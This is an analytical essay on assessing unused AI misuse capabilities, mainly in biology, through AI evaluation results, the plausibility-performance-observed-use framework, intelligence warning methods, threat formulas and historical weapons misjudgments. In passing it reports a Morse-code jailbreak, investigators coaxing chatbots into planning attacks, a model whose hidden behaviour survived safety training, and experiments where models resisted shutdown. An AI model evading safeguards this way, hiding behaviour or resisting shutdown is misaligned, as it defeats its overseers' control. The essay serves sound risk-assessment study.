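# Judging Dangerous AI Capabilities Before Anyone Has Misused Them

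## What an unused capability is, and why it is hard to judge

A latent misuse capability is an AI model's ability to help a person do something harmful, when no adversary is known to have used that ability. Companies that build models, institutes that test them and officials who plan for attacks all have to judge such capabilities, usually before there is any attack to learn from. They can draw on AI evaluation, which measures what models can do, and on intelligence studies, which has worked since the Second World War on estimating what a hidden opponent may do next.

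A current example comes from biology, where SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in the autumn of 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on a test of hard virology questions, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. The score excludes questions the model refused and comes from a version with the biological filters switched off, so it reflects what the model knows rather than how much it would help a member of the public. Answering questions correctly doesn't show that a model can do the practical work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports a separate test that compared models with PhD biologists on practical steps. The leading models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented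 procedures, but results were mixed on steps that called for biological creativity, and the models could not automate the whole process.

Anthropic, a rival developer, reached a similar judgement about its own Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company says it is somewhat uncertain about this judgement.

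There is much less evidence about use. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support" the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. "Could support" describes what the research might have served. It doesn't establish what the scientists intended or that an attack took place.

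Brent and McKelvey (2025) base the conclusion in their title, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, largely on what the models can do. They think earlier assessments relied too heavily on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that written instructions supposedly cannot convey, as a barrier to attackers. A sceptic can point to the lack of attacks using the same models and conclude that the danger is mostly theoretical. Both conclusions go further than their evidence. Test scores don't measure *intent*, an actor's will to cause a particular harm. Records of *observed use*, documented cases of people using an AI system for a given harmful purpose, also include only the cases that somebody noticed.

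In this field, *capability* means what an actor can do with the tools available to them. SecureBio measured a tool, but how much an attacker could do with it also depends on the attacker's skill, money, materials and patience, which no benchmark of the model alone can measure.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers the most useful way to organize the evidence. It divides the question of how likely bad actors are to apply an AI system to a particular malicious use into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Someone has to name the malicious use before any of these stages can start. Evaluators can find candidates by asking specialists, studying misuse of earlier technologies or working through published lists of risks, but the framework reduces uncertainty only about harms that someone has already thought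 of.

*Plausibility* asks whether X can do Y even once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to get the system to do what it should not. Other AI systems increasingly do some of this testing, since they can produce many test cases at low cost. Testers don't need to produce the harm itself. If a model can design novel, harmless chemical formulas, Goldstein and Sastry would already treat the design of harmful ones as plausible. They also suggest a safety margin, under which Y may count as plausible if a model fails at it but comes close enough that further training could make it succeed.

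Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four widely used chatbots to help plan such attacks. This shows that the chatbots would help, but not that the plans were any good, or better than what the investigators could have found elsewhere.

The uncertainty at this stage is about whether a model can do a dangerous task. One success shows that it can, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers asked badly. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem (*elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools or further training). They cite a finding that a model did better when the prompt began by telling it to take a deep breath, which there would be no principled reason to try. Testers can partly address the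 problem by training the model on the dangerous task. If it still fails, it is unlikely to manage the task by default.

Even so, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants. It mentions a system that gave dangerous instructions when users wrote to it in Morse code, a weakness researchers found only after the system's release.

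Who does the testing also matters. A developer's own staff know best how to get results out of the model, but they may lack knowledge of weapons or crime, and they may feel pressure to let a product ship. Outside testers bring a wider range of expertise, but they often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which Goldstein and Sastry worry could deter them from speaking up about what they find.

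*Performance* is how well X does Y, including how reliably and cheaply it does so and how much trouble it gives the user. The cheapest way to measure it is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as SecureBio's virology test. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, but they can mislead because a model may have seen the answers in training and because an exam only loosely resembles a real project.

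Experiments give better evidence of what a capability would do if misused. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written either by people or by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. But nobody can run such an experiment for most of the harms at issue here. A fully informative test of AI propaganda would require giving a new model to an actual propaganda agency, and such a test of a biological weapon would be too horrific to consider.

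The most important measure at this stage is *uplift*, how much a model improves a person's performance at a task compared with the tools they already had. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate the need for that comparison with a 2023 exercise in which MIT students used a chatbot to identify four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew considerable attention from policymakers and the press. It had no comparison group using, for example, an ordinary search engine, so it showed only that uplift was plausible, but readers took it as a finding about performance. Follow-up studies that tested for uplift had less clear results.

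The same caution applies to the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. They are much stronger evidence than a single alarming conversation, and they belong to the performance stage. But they compare a model with an expert, whereas uplift compares a person who has the model with a similar person who does not. A model could beat every virologist on the exam and still give a clumsy beginner little help, while a model with a mediocre score could supply the one piece that a capable group was missing. Goldstein and Sastry also point out that an attacker has little reason to adopt an expensive, unreliable model if it produces nothing better than existing tools do.

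*Observed use* refers to whether anyone actually does this. Companies that run a model on their own computers can monitor requests. When anyone can download the model, the evidence has to come from journalists, investigators who work from public sources, leaked chat logs, and discussions on criminal forums. Incident databases allow some comparison across cases.

Goldstein and Sastry propose that investigators record what the misuse consists of, who is behind it and how often it happens. Any of these may differ from laboratory predictions. For example, testers might fear that terrorists will ask a model for new chemical weapons, then find that terrorists use it to plan timing and logistics, or that the people who ask about chemistry work for a state.

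This stage reduces uncertainty about which actors outside the laboratory will attempt misuse and how their attempts will fare against defences. Its evidence is valuable because it is direct, but it is incomplete in a way that is hard to correct. Many cases go undetected, and if these differ systematically from the detected ones, any analysis of the detected ones will be biased. The observations also do not carry over easily to newer systems, since people who had no use for an older model may find a newer one useful enough to try.

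### The gap between performance and observed use

A latent misuse capability lies between the performance stage and the observed-use stage. Evaluators have shown that the model can do all or much of the task, and have some measure of how well. But when they look for actual use, they find either nothing or, as with the scientists whom Anthropic blocked, something that fits several explanations. Goldstein and Sastry intended observed use to fill the gap that laboratory tests leave. When there is no use to observe, evaluators have to infer what observation would have shown them.

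Judging the danger of an unused capability involves several separate questions: whether anyone wants to cause the harm, whether they would choose a model over the means they already have, what they would still lack once they had the model, and whether anyone else would know if someone had already tried. Running the benchmark again would not help settle any of these questions, though a better measure of uplift would help with the second.

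Analysts also tend to answer these questions by imagining what they would do themselves, an error that Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring. They give an example of a mistaken expectation from the 1980s, when US government analysts feared that public source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into American networks. The analysts were right that the technology could be misused, but it was criminals who misused it, by encrypting their communications to hide from the police.

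### The same problem in warning intelligence

Warning intelligence is the branch of intelligence work that tries to keep a country's leaders from being surprised. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, traces it in the United States to the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, after which the government wanted a discipline devoted to seeing the next such attack coming. Ordinary analysis tends to ask what is most likely. Warning analysts give more weight to what is possible, look for departures from a normal baseline, and have to get their message to someone with the power to act while there is still time. (Getting the message through does not always prevent the surprise.)

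Intelligence analysts who try to warn of attacks face the same kind of problem as AI evaluators. The attack has not happened, and the actor who might carry it out has every reason to hide the preparations and may not have decided whether to go ahead. A US task force on warning observed in 1992 that a foreign leader's intentions are often unsettled early in a crisis, so analysts would have to anticipate decisions the leader has not yet made. The same is true of a person who has a grievance and an account with an AI company. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the classic American handbook on warning during the Cold War, called warning a hypothesis "whose validity can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late" (quoted in Proctor).

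Practitioners usually divide warning into two kinds. *Strategic warning* is notice that a kind of attack is becoming possible or likely, without its time, place or method. *Tactical warning* is notice of a particular attack, specific enough to stop it. These definitions are close to those of Jack Davis of the CIA, who contrasted broad dangers with specific ones. Grabo instead defined strategic warning as an assessment that the enemy had decided, or probably had decided, to use force, and considered tactical warning a matter for military operations, not national intelligence. Proctor finds the usage so muddled that he would stop using both terms.

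The distinction is still useful for AI because it clarifies what a capability test can provide. SecureBio's results can contribute to strategic warning, but a score on a virology exam cannot reveal that a particular group plans a particular attack next month. Learning that requires someone to monitor the group or its requests to the model.

An AI evaluator has one large advantage over an intelligence officer, who cannot run an enemy's army through exercises to see what it can do. The evaluator can test a model directly by giving it the same task a thousand times, removing its safeguards, or giving it better tools to see what changes. This makes the part of the estimate that concerns the model far firmer than most of what warning analysts have had to work with. The tests don't cover the people who might misuse the model, who remain as hidden as ever.

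Methods from warning and related fields have only recently begun to reach AI. Structured analytic techniques are written procedures that make an analyst's assumptions and reasoning explicit so that others can check them. Song and colleagues found in 2025 that these techniques were "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment", although nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control rely on such methods. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has since used one of the techniques they list, the Delphi method, with a panel of 272 specialists. In this method, experts give their judgements and revise them in the light of one another's reasons.

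The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) analyses AI threats in national security terms, by actors, intentions and capabilities, and recommends early-warning systems for dangerous capabilities. Less formal sources make similar proposals. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, calls for a US government council to meet weekly and piece together weak signals. A forum post, *from benchmark to threat model using capability trajectories*, proposes treating benchmark trends as strategic intelligence.

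Of these, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) comes closest to a working method. It adopts the intelligence practice of listing *indicators*, events one would expect if a threat were developing, and separating them from *indications*, the evidence that those events have happened. It names seven indicators and grades the overall situation on a scale from 0 to 5. However, it deals with AI systems that escape their operators' control. Evaluators can test the model they are watching for that threat, but a warning system for misuse would also have to cover people.

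## Threat as capability multiplied by intent

Intelligence analysts usually treat a threat as a combination of capability and intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the standard formula to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula describes how threatening one state looks to another, which may differ from how dangerous it is. If threat is capability multiplied by intent, removing either one reduces it to zero. Singer, who was writing about disarmament, wanted to remove capability by putting weapons in the custody of the United Nations, but states did not adopt the plan. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat disappeared because the Soviet Union's hostile intent ended when it fell. The weapons remained, and a new government can become hostile much faster than it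 can build an arsenal, which is one reason planners hesitate to rely on intent.

Many people in the field, including Proctor, describe the same idea as capability "plus" intent, but adding and multiplying give different answers. Suppose an analyst scores each factor from 0 to 10. An actor with a capability of 9 and an intent of 0 poses a threat of 9 if the scores are added and 0 if they are multiplied. Multiplication fits how governments treat well-armed allies. It also makes a gain in capability matter more when the actor is more hostile. Raising capability from 3 to 6 adds 3 points to the threat if intent is 1 and 24 points if intent is 8. These scores have no natural units, so they can rank actors at best, and Greenhough sensibly calls Singer's equation a "quasi-formula".

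Multiplying by zero causes trouble in practice. Whitfield, Buehring and Bassett report that security advisers at the US Department of Homeland Security objected to a multiplied risk score in 2010. The advisers thought it wrong to assign zero risk to a place where an attack could do great damage just because the reported threat was tiny or nil. Whitfield and his co-authors proposed a different way to combine the numbers, but the multiplication is probably not at fault.

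A threat recorded as zero usually means that nobody has reported one, and the right entry is then a small number with a wide margin of error. Even a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people amounts to an expected 100 deaths a year. Entering zero is an easy mistake to make with a latent misuse capability, because the analyst may know of no adversary who wants to cause the harm. If the analyst therefore scores intent as zero, the calculated threat is zero however capable the model is.

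### Adding the target: vulnerability and consequence

Singer's formula leaves out the attacker's potential targets. American security agencies later adopted a longer formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes it as widely used. The Federation of American Scientists places Singer's product within threat, which covers the actors and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. In the version that risk analysts use, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss, so the product is an expected loss.

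Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the factors depend on one another. Suppose guards leave a site open on half of all days, and a group that watches the site attacks only on those days and always succeeds. An analyst using averages would set threat and vulnerability at 0.5 each and get a 25% chance of a successful attack on any given day, but the true figure is 50%. At a second site, attackers strike on 60% of days without watching first and succeed 60% of the time, which gives a 36% chance. The formula wrongly ranks the second site as more dangerous.

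Cox's other main objection was that attackers adapt. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking chooses the third, because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two probably won't work. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker used it to choose. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might copy the defender's top choice, which would make the top prediction correct even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

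Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, since attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Spending the whole defence budget against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting it between the two plans saves 576,000. If the attacker can't learn much from research, concentrating on B is the better policy. An AI model that helps people investigate their options could therefore change which attack they choose as well as how well they carry it out.

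Ezell and colleagues, whose work Brown and Cox were criticising, defended the formula. They replied that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't show the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, though a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads people in practice. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break risk down, but wrote risk as a "function" of the three, which leaves open how they combine. The Federation of American Scientists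 treats the product as a rule of thumb. It seems right to use the formula as a list of things to estimate, with a warning that changing one may change the others.

### Capabilities or intentions

An old military rule holds that intelligence officers should estimate what the enemy can do and leave aside what he intends to do. The rule comes from the needs of commanders in the field. The standard example is from the Korean War. In November 1950, Allied forces advanced towards the Chinese border without preparing for a Chinese offensive, because their leaders presumed that China did not intend to intervene. China intervened, and the result was close to a disaster.

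Planning around capabilities is attractive because they usually change more slowly than intentions and are easier to see. A government can reverse its policy overnight but needs months or years to raise an army. Grabo adds in *Warning Intelligence* that political preparations for war are easy to conceal or fake, and few are strictly necessary, whereas an army about to attack has to move troops and supplies. Proctor quotes Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack, who concluded that it is "always safer" to plan mainly around the enemy's capabilities.

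Judging by capability alone makes every strong state a threat. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how a state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbours less secure. They arm in turn, and all of them can end up worse off even if none wanted to change the status quo. Ignoring intentions makes this problem worse, because a frightened state then looks the same as an aggressive one. It can also be dangerous when a state really is aggressive. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo suggests that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s.

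Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst, thought both sides of this dispute overstated the difference between judging capabilities and judging intentions. Capabilities can be very hard to estimate. American analysts overestimated Soviet missile forces in the 1950s, and most estimates of the Chinese forces gathering in Manchuria in 1950 were at most half the true number. Intentions are sometimes plain. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could hardly have doubted that the Allies meant to invade, though Allied deception misled them about the details. During the Vietnam War, analysts could often tell several days ahead that a Communist offensive was coming, but not whether the units had the supplies to carry it out.

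Grabo proposed inferring intentions partly from capabilities. States don't normally assemble huge forces at great expense without expecting to use them, so a sudden buildup beyond any defensive need is strong evidence of intent. What the buildup means still depends on the political context, and Grabo thought that analysts who misread a crisis had more often misunderstood the opponent's goals than failed to notice its forces.

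Inferring intent from capability largely fails for AI. A Soviet military buildup was evidence of intent because the Soviet leadership had chosen and paid for it. When a company releases a more capable model, millions of people gain the capability at once, and nearly all of them wanted help with something else. Their having the capability is therefore no evidence of what they intend. Evidence of intent would have to come from deliberate actions, such as seeking out materials that only the harmful project needs.

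### When the adversary is a population

Singer's formula assumes a single opponent whose intentions an analyst can at least try to read. Proctor argues that "intent" makes sense only where particular decision-makers control what happens, and that it fits neither sudden shocks to complex systems nor slow shifts in underlying conditions. The concept only partly fits misuse of AI, because someone would intend any given attack, but the spread of the ability to attack is a slow shift that can happen without anyone intending it.

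For an unknown population, the formula becomes a count:

expected attempts per year = number of people able × share willing

"Able" means capable of a serious attempt with the tools available, and "willing" means that the person would make one in a given year if able. This makes intent a rate, like the rate of house fires, which can be used without knowing what any particular person intends.

Suppose, for illustration, that one able person in a million is willing to make an attempt in any year. If 10,000 people are able, the expected number of attempts is 0.01 a year, or about one a century, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 1%. Now suppose a model raises the number able to 1,000,000 while the share willing stays the same. The expected number rises to one a year, and the chance of at least one rises to about 63%. The chance is below 100% because some years would bring more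 than one attempt and others none. In general, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number able and p is the share willing.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently and that willingness has nothing to do with skill. Both assumptions could easily be false, and the answer depends on how they fail:

| Assumption about willingness | Yearly chance with 10,000 able | Yearly chance with 1,000,000 able |
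|---|---|---|
| One per million, independent of skill and of other people | 1% | 63% |
| The newcomers are a hundredth as willing as the original 10,000 | 1% | 2% |
| The original 10,000 are a tenth as willing as the newcomers | 0.1% | 63% |
| Everyone is ten times as willing in one year out of ten, and unwilling in the rest | 1% | 10% |

In the second row, the people most determined to do harm have already acquired the skill, so making a hundred times as many people able only doubles the danger. In the third row, long training and a career to lose keep experts from acting, and a model that removes the need for training raises the danger several hundredfold. The number to look for is therefore the willingness of the people who become able because of the model, not the average willingness of the population.

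In the last row, people do not act independently. A war or a popular extremist movement might make many people willing at the same time. The expected number of attempts over a decade is the same as in the first row, but about ten come in one year and most years are quiet. Nine quiet years would then be little evidence about the tenth. People may also act in groups. If willing people always came in tens and made one attempt between them, the 63% would fall to about 10%, though each attempt would have more people and skills behind it.

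Successes may also rise much less than attempts. If everyone were equally willing, and half of the experts' attempts worked but only one in a hundred of the newcomers' did, the hundredfold rise in attempts would only triple the expected number of successes. A model might change willingness too, since someone who never considered an attack because it looked impossible may reconsider once it looks easy. Capability and intent would then no longer be separate factors, which is Cox's objection again.

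### Judging AI on capability alone

The 2026 forum post that proposed treating benchmark trends as strategic intelligence also argues that assessors of AI threats should drop intent and look only at capability, because an AI system's intent is too ambiguous to assess. A system's apparent goals shift with context, and the post cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which hidden behaviour in a model survived safety training.

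This argument mixes two meanings of intent. The evidence is about what the *model* might be disposed to do, and the post's leading example is an AI agent good enough at software engineering to improve itself. In misuse, the intent that matters is the *human user's*. A model with no goals of its own could still help a murderer, and an analyst can't infer the number of murderers from uncertainty about the model's goals. The model's dispositions do matter in one way. If it reliably refuses dangerous requests, fewer people are able to use it for harm, so this effect belongs under capability.

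The Federation of American Scientists separates the two meanings more successfully. It keeps the formula threat = intent × capability, and advises policymakers to ask of any proposal whether the actor is a human, a human working with an AI system, or the AI system itself. Its human actors include states, criminals, terrorists and others with different incentives, and are much closer to a population than to Singer's single rival. It discusses AI systems separately as possible threat actors, and notes that even for them, greater capability does not automatically produce harmful intent and that researchers still dispute how to interpret experiments in which models resisted shutdown. The Federation also describes cases where the human and the AI system are hard to separate as actors, as when a system influences which options its user thinks feasible or urgent.

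Handel makes a better argument for judging misuse on capability alone. Tests cover the model but not its users, so it may be safer to plan for what those users could do. But the old objection applies here too. A model that is good at virology is useful to vaccine researchers as well as attackers, and a rule based only on capability would treat every strong general-purpose model as a threat and give no basis for deciding which harms to worry about first. The risk also depends on intent. If a million people are able to make an attempt and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 63%. If each person's chance is one in ten million, the yearly chance of an attempt is about 10%.

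The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, whom Proctor quotes, thought that in cyberspace "the issue of capabilities has basically disappeared", while intentions were as opaque as ever. If almost everyone has the tools, measuring capability no longer helps to tell one actor from another, so assessors have to estimate intent. They don't need to consider intent, however, if a model doesn't enable anyone new to cause harm and doesn't help people who already could to succeed more often or do more damage.

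## How unused weapons were misjudged in the past

Intelligence agencies have often had to judge weapons that nobody had yet used, and later evidence has shown how accurate a few of those judgments were. Western governments underestimated the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. Foreign agencies almost completely overlooked the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq still had weapons that it had in fact destroyed years earlier.

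### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States announced in November 1969 that it would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and it had destroyed its stocks by the end of 1972. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Their governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, which gave no country the right to check whether the others were complying.

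A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme, Leitenberg told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name only. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas put the programme's staff at 65,000 in their earlier history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

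Much of this capability was idle. The Soviet Union kept at least seven or eight plants ready to begin large-scale production within a year of an order, in anticipation of a major war with the United States. An outsider who counted the stockpiled weapons would still have missed most of what the Soviet Union could do.

The best public clue to the Soviet biological weapons program came from an accident in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Livestock do catch anthrax naturally, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The argument lasted until after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when researchers led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had lived and worked and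 found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. By then the US government had been accusing the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention for years, but nobody could work out from a leak at one site how many other sites there were.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet research facility, defected to Britain and described a much larger effort than Western agencies had estimated. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg, who has seen Politburo documents from the period, is certain that Gorbachev knew about it. Soviet military officers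 also habitually lied to Gorbachev, so even a spy in his office might not have got the full story. Gorbachev's successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992 under American pressure. After more defections, the American and British governments said it was still running that September.

Western agencies' main mistake was to underestimate the size of the capability. Soviet intent was hard to judge at the time and still is. Even with the Politburo documents, Leitenberg cannot fully say what Soviet leaders wanted the weapons for or whom they would have used them against. Some outsiders overestimated the capability, reporting that the Soviet Union had put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence of that, and the delivery systems he did find could reach Europe and China but, in the United States, only Alaska.

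Soviet intelligence had a similar problem with the United States. After November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret US programme was continuing. The White House learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the agencies had stopped it by the middle of that year. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the imaginary programme. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not caused the Soviet expansion, but that it was a foolish risk because the Soviets might have believed it.

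### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided the group should bring it about. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, thinks the 1990 parliamentary election prompted this decision, because the group spent millions of dollars on it and received very few votes. On 20 March 1995, members of the group released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

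Foreign intelligence services had mostly overlooked the group rather than misread it. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes an organisation with more than $1 billion in assets that recruited scientists in Japan and Russia to develop such weapons. A senior American law enforcement official told the staff that "they weren't on our radar screen". Senator Sam Nunn also said US intelligence had seen no sign of trouble before the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vulnerable to Cult Attacks, Sen. Nunn Says*.

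The Japanese police had more evidence. In 1990 they arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell and a strange residue around one of its buildings. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In June 1994 Aum killed people with sarin in Matsumoto, and the police at first suspected a local resident. Aum had therefore already used sarin before the subway attack in March 1995, but the authorities had not stopped the group.

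The fullest account of the weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation. The team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group, some on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early research, summarises what the team learned.

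Aum seriously tried to use two biological agents between 1990 and 1993 and apparently harmed nobody with either, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks this is most likely because the group never obtained a dangerous strain of either agent. He thinks it would probably have failed at a later stage even if it had.

The group's credentials made it look capable. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. But he lacked practical experience with bacteria, which Danzig thought mattered a great deal. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a suitably trained person could follow a recipe in chemistry. The group therefore failed at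 biological weapons but succeeded at chemical ones with the same money. An analyst who judged it by its degrees and funding would have overrated its biology, while one who saw how bad its biology was might have dismissed the group altogether, just as it was turning to chemical weapons.

Aum's structure both helped and hurt it. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the murders and attacks, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were working on. Each crime made it harder for someone in the inner circle to leave. But the weapons programme also changed with Asahara's whims, and its members, who had short attention spans, spent time on plasma guns and on searching Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes. The arrests of 1990 set the programme back even though the police didn't know about it, because members assumed that a raid was coming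 and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities.

Aum started again in 1992 and kept trying despite repeated failures. Those failures were good evidence of poor skills, but its persistence was also strong evidence of intent. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may come before a successful one. He also thinks that Aum failed as much because of its own bungling as because the task was difficult, so a more competent group might do better. Aum lacked hands-on skill, a barrier that Brent and McKelvey think people now overrate when they assess AI models.

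Outsiders missed Aum's intent, which would have been hard to identify in advance. CNAS (2011) compares the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and some are loaded. Few police forces could investigate every eccentric religious group with chemistry graduates among its members. After the attack, opinion swung the other way, and prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Scholars still debate whether this preoccupation led the United States to neglect more conventional terrorism before September 2001.

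Asahara concluded from his group's failures that Americans had deliberately exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the US government had such a plan.

### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it probably held between 100 and 500 tons of chemical weapons. An American-led coalition invaded in March 2003 and found none of this. The WMD Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

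The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, judged in *Regime Strategic Intent* and its companion chapters that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme and destroyed his undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had abandoned the biological programme by 1996. He wanted United Nations sanctions lifted and feared that the discovery of a weapons programme would prevent it. He intended to rebuild some of these capabilities once the sanctions had gone, mainly because of Iran. Part of this account comes from prisoners who had reason to lie because they feared prosecution, and the investigators could not document that Iraq had destroyed every biological weapon. But they searched the most suspicious sites and found no stockpiles.

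The agencies were thus roughly right about Saddam's long-term aims but wrong about the weapons he had. They had little recent evidence of weapons, so they began from his record of using chemical weapons, deceiving inspectors and failing to account for old stocks. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* accepts that this was a reasonable starting point, but criticises analysts for coming to presume that Iraq had the weapons and requiring proof that it did *not*. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that the nuclear programme was dormant.

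An earlier mistake helps explain why they set such a high standard. In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq did have such a programme and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. They correctly concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding things, and for the next decade, when they failed to find something, they assumed Iraq was hiding it.

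Almost no evidence could count against the presumption that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most US intelligence agencies decided that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called the rocket explanation a "cover story". Satellite images from 2001 contradicted an informant's description of a biological weapons site, and analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception. When several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, intelligence officers tended to treat this as disinformation.

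When inspectors search a country for hidden weapons and find none, that is not a reason to think the weapons are more likely to exist, however good the country is at hiding them. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that a country has hidden weapons, and inspectors then find nothing. If there are no weapons, the inspectors are certain to find nothing. If there are weapons and the country hides them well, the inspectors might still find nothing 90% of the time. The analyst's estimate should then fall from 80% to about 78%. If the country were better at hiding weapons, the estimate would fall less.

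Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors was a different kind of evidence, and a reasonable person could take it as a sign of guilt. The commission conceded that it is hard to believe someone has nothing to hide when he acts as if he does. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam was bluffing, because he did not want Iran and his other rivals to know how weak he was. One human source had come close to this explanation before the war, saying that for Iraq to admit that it had no such weapons would be tantamount to suicide in the Middle East. Yet in 12 years the agencies did not produce a single paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. A senior intelligence officer told the commission that it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise in arguing the other side. (Methods that make analysts score every explanation, such as the analysis of competing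 hypotheses, are meant to prevent this.)

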